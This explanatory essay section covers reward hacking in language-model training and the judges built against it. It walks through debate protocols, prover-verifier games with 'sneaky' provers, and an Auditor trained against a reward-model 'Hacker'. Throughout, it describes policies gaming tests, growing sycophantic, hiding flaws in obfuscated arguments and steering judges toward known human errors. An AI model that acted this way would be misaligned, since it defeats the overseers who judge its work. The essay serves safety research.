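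A related idea is to reward the policy more for reporting a loophole in a test than for passing the test. The policy could support its report with two nearly identical wrong answers, one that uses the loophole and passes, and one that doesn't and fails. That would be easy to check, but rewarding such reports might also make the policy better at finding loopholes. Both ideas are speculative, and neither has been tried in experiments.

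### Conditions that favour competence

The evidence on exposure and difficulty points to four conditions under which training is likely to reinforce competent work before it reinforces an exploit:

- The tasks have honest solutions, and the starting policy already finds them fairly often.
- The starting policy rarely produces exploits.
- The judge rarely accepts the exploits that do appear, and accepts them less often than the average answer to the same problem.
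- The policy has an honest way to decline a task that it can't do, and gains nothing by declining one that it can.

The first condition conflicts with the purpose of training. The advantage formula also applies to honest solutions, so a policy that solves a problem once in eight attempts gets the same large advantage of 2.47 for its correct answer. Removing hard problems would therefore remove some of the most useful training signal along with the strongest pressure to cheat. A developer could instead start with easier problems and add harder ones as the policy improves, which would keep the solve rate from falling too low.

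Developers can estimate the second and third conditions before training. Lyu and colleagues found every planted trick that was common enough to win, using 4,000 sampled answers per starting policy and set of problems, about 5% of the number in one training run. But such an audit covers only the exploits someone thought to look for, and its results go out of date as the policy changes. The self-praise runs in CHERRL looked clean for more than 450 steps, so a developer planning a long run would have to repeat the audit during training. It would also make sense to fix the flaws that the judge accepts most readily, even if the starting policy hardly ever produces them.

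## Judges strengthened by an opponent

Developers could train a second model to find exploits that nobody has thought to audit for, rewarding it whenever it exposes a fault in the first model's work. The judge would then only have to decide whether a reported fault is real, which is often easier than finding it.

A model rewarded for winning accusations has an incentive to accuse honest work too. Suppose it finds 95% of exploits and the judge upholds 95% of its true accusations, so the pair catches about 90% of exploits. Suppose the model also accuses every honest attempt, and the judge wrongly upholds 10% of those accusations. The pair then performs like the 90% monitor in the coding environment, under which honest work earns more reward than exploits for a policy that solves more than about 20% of the problems. A judge that couldn't reach this level alone might reach it with an opponent's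 help, as long as the opponent can find the faults and the judge can recognise false accusations.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue in front of a human judge. Each system answers a question, and then they take turns making short statements. The judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information, and one side's gain is the other's loss. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

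Their first example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the judge now leans towards Alaska. Bob answers that an express passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

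If Alice had responded to Bali by proposing Hawaii, she would have lost for failing to defend Alaska. This rule keeps the debate to a single line of argument, so the judge never has to compare everything about every destination. Neither debater has to defend a false answer, since Bob could also have proposed Alaska.

Debate saves the judge the most work when a claim splits into parts. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She has to say how many are in each half, and she claims 15 below 50 and 11 from 50 to 99. The first number is right, so Bob disputes the second. Alice then claims six primes from 50 to 74 and five from 75 to 99. The second range has only four, so Bob disputes that count. After about seven rounds they reach a single number, such as 91, which Alice has to call prime. The judge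 divides it by 7 and sees that she is wrong. With a billion numbers, the debate would take only about 30 rounds.

Irving and colleagues prove that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to fast calculations can settle any problem in the class PSPACE. A computer can solve these problems with a manageable amount of memory, but may need an astronomical amount of time. But the proof applies to debaters with unlimited computing power. Bob can expose Alice's false count only if he knows which half is wrong, and no known method of counting primes is fast enough for very large ranges.

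### When nobody can find the flaw

Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges, each about equally likely to contain it, and says that none contains a factor. Bob can run a fast test that shows the number isn't prime, so he knows that one of Alice's ten statements is false. To identify which one, he would have to find the factor, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. If he guesses, he has one chance in ten of picking the false statement, and one in a million of guessing right six rounds in a row.

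This is an obfuscated argument, a false argument whose flaw is much harder to find than the argument was to make. Alice doesn't need to know where the flaw is. The judge can't just side with Bob whenever Bob says he suspects a flaw somewhere, because Bob could say the same about a sound argument. In this example the judge could run the fast test instead, but there may be no such test for a long argument that a program is secure.

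Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, note that such arguments also emerged unplanned in earlier experiments. When debaters can use them, lying is no harder than refuting a lie.

### What honesty costs in theory

One way to prevent obfuscation is to make the first debater write out the entire argument in steps small enough for a person to check. The second debater then picks one step, and the judge checks only that step. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) prove that under these rules an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computation, even against a liar with unlimited computing power.

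Their example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The first debater decides which studies to include and predicts, for each decision, how human raters would judge the study. It might give a 75% chance that a rater would find a clear flaw in the method. If the second debater disputes this, raters judge that one study. The first debater wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 75%, and otherwise loses.

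The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it depends on how sensitive the conclusion is to each judgement. If changing the probability of every judgement by up to one percentage point changes the probability of the conclusion by at most K points, the number of judgements grows with K². With K = 1 and the constants in the published protocol, settling one disputed step would take about 20 million judgements. Constants in proofs are often far from the best possible, so a practical version might need many fewer.

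Writing out the whole argument also takes a lot of work. For a large program, the debater would have to document how and why every part works. Some true conclusions may have no argument that a person could check, even with plenty of time.

Prover–estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues proposed in 2025, doesn't require the full argument. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into a few subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the next round divides that subclaim further. A human judges the last round. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she is right about its direction, and loses if she is wrong.

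Bob no longer has to find the factor of the 600-digit number. He can say one of the ten ranges contains it and give each range a 90% chance of being empty. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either. If she picks a range and says Bob's 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing from the obfuscation.

Bob can use the same tactic against a sound argument. If Alice's conclusion requires ten subclaims to be true, Bob can cast a little doubt on each and still say that the conclusion is probably false. The theorem therefore requires the argument to be stable, meaning that if each subclaim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρε of being wrong, for some small number ρ. When two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies find this has ρ = 4. A claim that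 needs ten subclaims to be true has ρ = 10.

The method may reject a true claim if Alice has no sufficiently stable argument for it. A false claim should still fail, whether or not the argument for it is stable. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of the definition of stability, and the July 2026 version corrects the error.

| | Doubly-efficient debate | Prover–estimator debate |
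|---|---|---|
| What the judge does | Checks one disputed step; the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the argument | Uses human judgement only in the last round |
| Honest side's computation | Roughly proportional to the length of the full argument, for a fixed K | An honest prover must be able to answer every subclaim; an honest estimator needs more computation than the prover |
| Dishonest side's computation | Unlimited | Unlimited for an estimator; limited for a prover |
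| Main assumptions | People could check the full argument; debaters predict human judgements accurately | A stable argument exists; the prover knows the answers to its subclaims |

The extra computation that an honest estimator needs is modest only if each claim has very few subclaims. The bound on this computation includes the factor q2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims per claim. This factor is 128 for two subclaims and about 11 billion for ten.

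Neither theorem covers a judge that makes systematic errors. Doubly-efficient debate allows human judgements to vary at random, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if people are consistently wrong about certain questions. In the arithmetic experiments described earlier, errors that followed a pattern harmed training much more than random errors did. A debater could learn to steer every dispute towards a question that people usually get wrong.

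### From equilibrium to training

These results describe what happens when the debaters play well. In an equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its strategy, and the theorem on prover–estimator debate says that the prover is nearly always right in such a state. More exactly, it considers a prover that commits to a strategy and an estimator that then responds as well as it can. If both come close enough to their best possible reward, the prover answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. "Close enough" means within

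ε/ρᵈ⁺¹,

where d is the number of levels into which the argument divides.

This formula is demanding. To guarantee that the prover is right more than 90% of the time, ε has to be 0.02. With ρ = 4 and five levels, both sides must then be within about 0.000005 of their best reward, on a scale where the final round is worth up to 1. The theorem also requires the prover to know the answers to its subclaims, and its arguments to be stable, on all but about five questions in a million. Ordinary training is much too noisy to meet these conditions. Debate might still work without them, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee it.

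Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that developers could tell from the prover's average reward whether training had succeeded. But in this example the theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of only 1/4,096, so developers would need a great many debates to measure it.

Training may also fail to stabilize. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any. One then starts lying again and wins until the other relearns how to expose lies. Training reinforces only what the debaters do, so they can lose a skill they stop using. Practising against earlier versions of the opponent can help, but Irving and colleagues know of no theory that guarantees stable training.

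"AI Safety via Debate" reports a small experiment in which the judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from a few pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters competed to convince it by choosing which six pixels it saw. The debaters could mislead the program by choosing unhelpful pixels, but they couldn't show it false ones. A debater writing in ordinary language has much more freedom to deceive.

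Results with language have been mixed. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes earlier experiments in which people debated questions about a text for one or two turns, which didn't significantly improve the judges' accuracy. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a broad review of safety methods, reports that longer debates between skilled people helped, but debates between copies of GPT-4 didn't. When the debaters had no information the judge lacked, debate did little better than asking a weak judge directly.

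The same review describes an experiment in which training debaters to compete with each other raised the judge's accuracy by about 4%. This is some evidence that training can make debate more informative, but the gain is small and the models in these studies are old. The studies also measure the judge's accuracy, so they don't show whether a policy trained on the verdicts would do better work, which is what matters for reward hacking.

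### Training a judge against a deceiver

An opponent can also give the judge examples of deception to learn from. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) tested this on school mathematics, using models from the GPT-4 family. A small verifier scored solutions written by a much larger prover. The researchers knew the answer to each problem, so they could always tell whether the verifier was right.

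In each round, the researchers first trained the verifier to score correct solutions higher than incorrect ones. They then trained the prover, telling it at random to be "helpful" or "sneaky". It earned reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with incorrect ones in the sneaky role. The researchers added the solutions from each round to the verifier's training data for the next. Both models started every round from their original state, so only this growing collection of examples carried over.

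The verifier became harder to fool, and with each round the sneaky prover needed more training before its wrong solutions were as convincing as correct ones. Its mistakes also became subtler. Early solutions contained several obvious errors, while later ones might contain a single wrong equation in otherwise sound work. In a pilot study, people with limited time became worse at spotting these mistakes as the rounds went on, though the researchers warn that the study had design flaws.

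One of their tests bears directly on whether a strong judge makes competent work the easiest way to earn reward. They trained a new prover only to convince the verifier, with no reward for being right or wrong, and counted the attack as successful if the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. A verifier trained with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power remained vulnerable until the fourth round. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier trained with a hundredth of the prover's computing power. This training can therefore make a judge much more robust even when it is far smaller than the policy. But the 20% threshold is low, so a prover could lose much of its ability on easy mathematics without the attack counting as successful.

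When the verifier was as large as the prover, it failed to become more robust from round to round, and the prover learned to write accurate solutions that were hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suggest this happened because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a similar model, although they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power also failed, perhaps because it was too weak to check the solutions.

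The result also depended on the reward. When the reward gave more priority to following the assigned role, the sneaky prover didn't consistently take longer to succeed in later rounds. The researchers suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers developed different writing styles, which would let the verifier tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

The helpful prover, trained to write convincing solutions, improved over the rounds, and people given 45 seconds per solution could check its work about as well as the original model's. A prover trained only to get the right answer solved more problems, but its solutions became nearly unreadable. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference in accuracy a "legibility tax". A developer who cares only about the final answer would have little reason to train for convincing solutions.

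### Auditing a reward model

The verifier's training depended on an answer key. When there is no key, developers use learned reward models. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to these models in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. They first trained a "Hacker" to get high scores from a fixed reward model while avoiding detection by an "Auditor". The Auditor is a small classifier that reads the reward model's internal activity and estimates the probability that a response is genuine.

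The Auditor learned to recognize genuine responses from answers that people had preferred, which the researchers also checked against measures of real quality. Its examples of exploits were Hacker responses that scored higher than the preferred answer but differed from it in a suspicious way. To find these, the researchers looked for responses that raised the score without moving the reward model's representation in the direction from the rejected answer to the preferred one. They also stored exploits that the Auditor had missed, so that it could still detect old exploits while learning new ones.

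They then trained a separate policy, multiplying its ordinary reward by Aᵞ, where A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that a response is genuine and γ controls how much the reward shrinks. With γ = 2, a response with A = 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, while one with A = 0.21 keeps 4%. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, in percentages except for the helpfulness score.

| Training | Gives in to a wrong user | Helpfulness | Games the tests | Passes hidden tests |
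|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1 | 44.8 | 3.8 | 31.6 |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6 | 79.2 | 56.9 | 37.1 |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1 | 70.4 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
| Reward reduced by the Auditor | 36.4 | 78.6 | 18.4 | 38.4 |

With the Auditor, the policy kept nearly all of the gain in helpfulness but almost none of the extra sycophancy. In programming, gaming fell by about two thirds compared with ordinary training, and the share of programs that passed the hidden tests rose by only 1.3 percentage points. Removing much of the reward for cheating therefore didn't prevent the policy from learning the task.

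In the same study, among responses with similarly high scores, genuine programs kept 80.5% of their reward and exploits kept 7.3%. At these rates, if a failed honest attempt earns nothing, honest work earns more on average than exploits once the policy solves more than about 9% of the problems. The policy solves far more than that on average, yet it gamed the tests 18.4% of the time. It may have cheated mainly on problems it could hardly ever solve, or found exploits that the Auditor was worse at recognising.

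The Auditor may do better than a retrained reward model because it uses information that the reward model's final score discards. When Beigi and colleagues compared genuine responses and exploits with similarly high rewards, the reward model's scores averaged 0.91 for the genuine responses and 0.89 for the exploits, while the Auditor's estimates averaged 0.89 and 0.21. They attribute the Auditor's advantage to the fact that it intervenes throughout, whereas retraining is a one-time repair that a policy can eventually get around. This explanation is incomplete, because they also stop updating the Auditor before they train the policy.

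The Auditor may also be harder to evade than Wong and colleagues' probes, which read the policy's own activity. The Auditor reads the activity of a fixed reward model, so the policy can affect that activity only through the text of its answers. The policy could still find text that the Auditor misjudges, and a longer training run would give it more chances. The method also can't correct mistakes in the human preferences, because the Auditor treats preferred answers as examples of good work.

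### Where the judge's knowledge comes from

One objection to training judges this way is that the policy has more to learn from than the judge does. A policy can write another answer and get another verdict as often as developers allow, so it can keep learning what the judge accepts. A judge needs human labels to learn what people want, at least in difficult cases, and these are slow and expensive to collect. An opponent can produce any number of suspicious answers and still not know which ones people would object to. On this view, an opponent may help the judge keep up for a while, but a policy that searches widely enough will eventually find mistakes that the labels don't cover.

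This problem is less severe in similar training methods for image generators, because the judge learns to tell generated pictures from real ones and so always has real pictures for comparison. Most work that people want from a language model has no comparable supply of answers known to be free of exploits, so the policy and the judge could both improve by their own measures while drifting towards the same misunderstanding of the task.

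The difference in quantity is real. Each of Lyu and colleagues' short runs gave a small policy 76,800 verdicts, not far below the 100,000 labelled pairs Gao and colleagues used to train their reward models. But a language model used as a judge has also been trained on a great deal of text about what people value and what they consider cheating. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents themselves identified the attack as unethical, so a model could have flagged the problem without any new human labels. A judge that assessed only the final answer would not have used that knowledge.

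The judge may also learn more from a label than the policy learns from a verdict. If a person marks one overwritten test as cheating, a judge that understands why may recognise many other ways of tampering with tests, while the policy has to find one that the judge doesn't recognise. This would follow if checking work is generally easier than producing it, but checking an obfuscated argument is no easier than producing one.

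Beigi and colleagues' experiments give the hope some support. An Auditor trained only on sycophancy reduced excessive length about nine tenths as much as one trained on length, and the reverse was also true. The sycophancy-trained Auditor did much less well on programming, where it lowered gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%, compared with 19.6% for an Auditor trained on programming. Exploitation generalised too. A Hacker trained only to game programming tests gave in to users 58.7% of the time, up from 36.2% before training. Both skills can therefore spread to new tasks, but these results don't show that judgement spreads further than exploitation.

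The objection is weaker where a program can establish the truth. Kirchner and colleagues added 100,000 synthetic mathematics problems to their data, so their verifier didn't depend on people to mark each solution. Debate could also reduce the need for labels by asking people to judge one disputed step instead of a whole piece of work. But the debaters would still have to predict how people would judge the other steps, which they would first need to learn from people.

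What people want from advice or essays may be unclear. A policy might add three paragraphs of warnings to a medical answer, and its opponent might call them padding. If some patients would find the warnings useful and others would miss the main advice because of them, more debate won't settle which answer deserves the higher reward, because somebody has to decide what the answer is for. An opponent can help by finding the cases where that decision matters, so that developers can reserve their limited human judgement for them.
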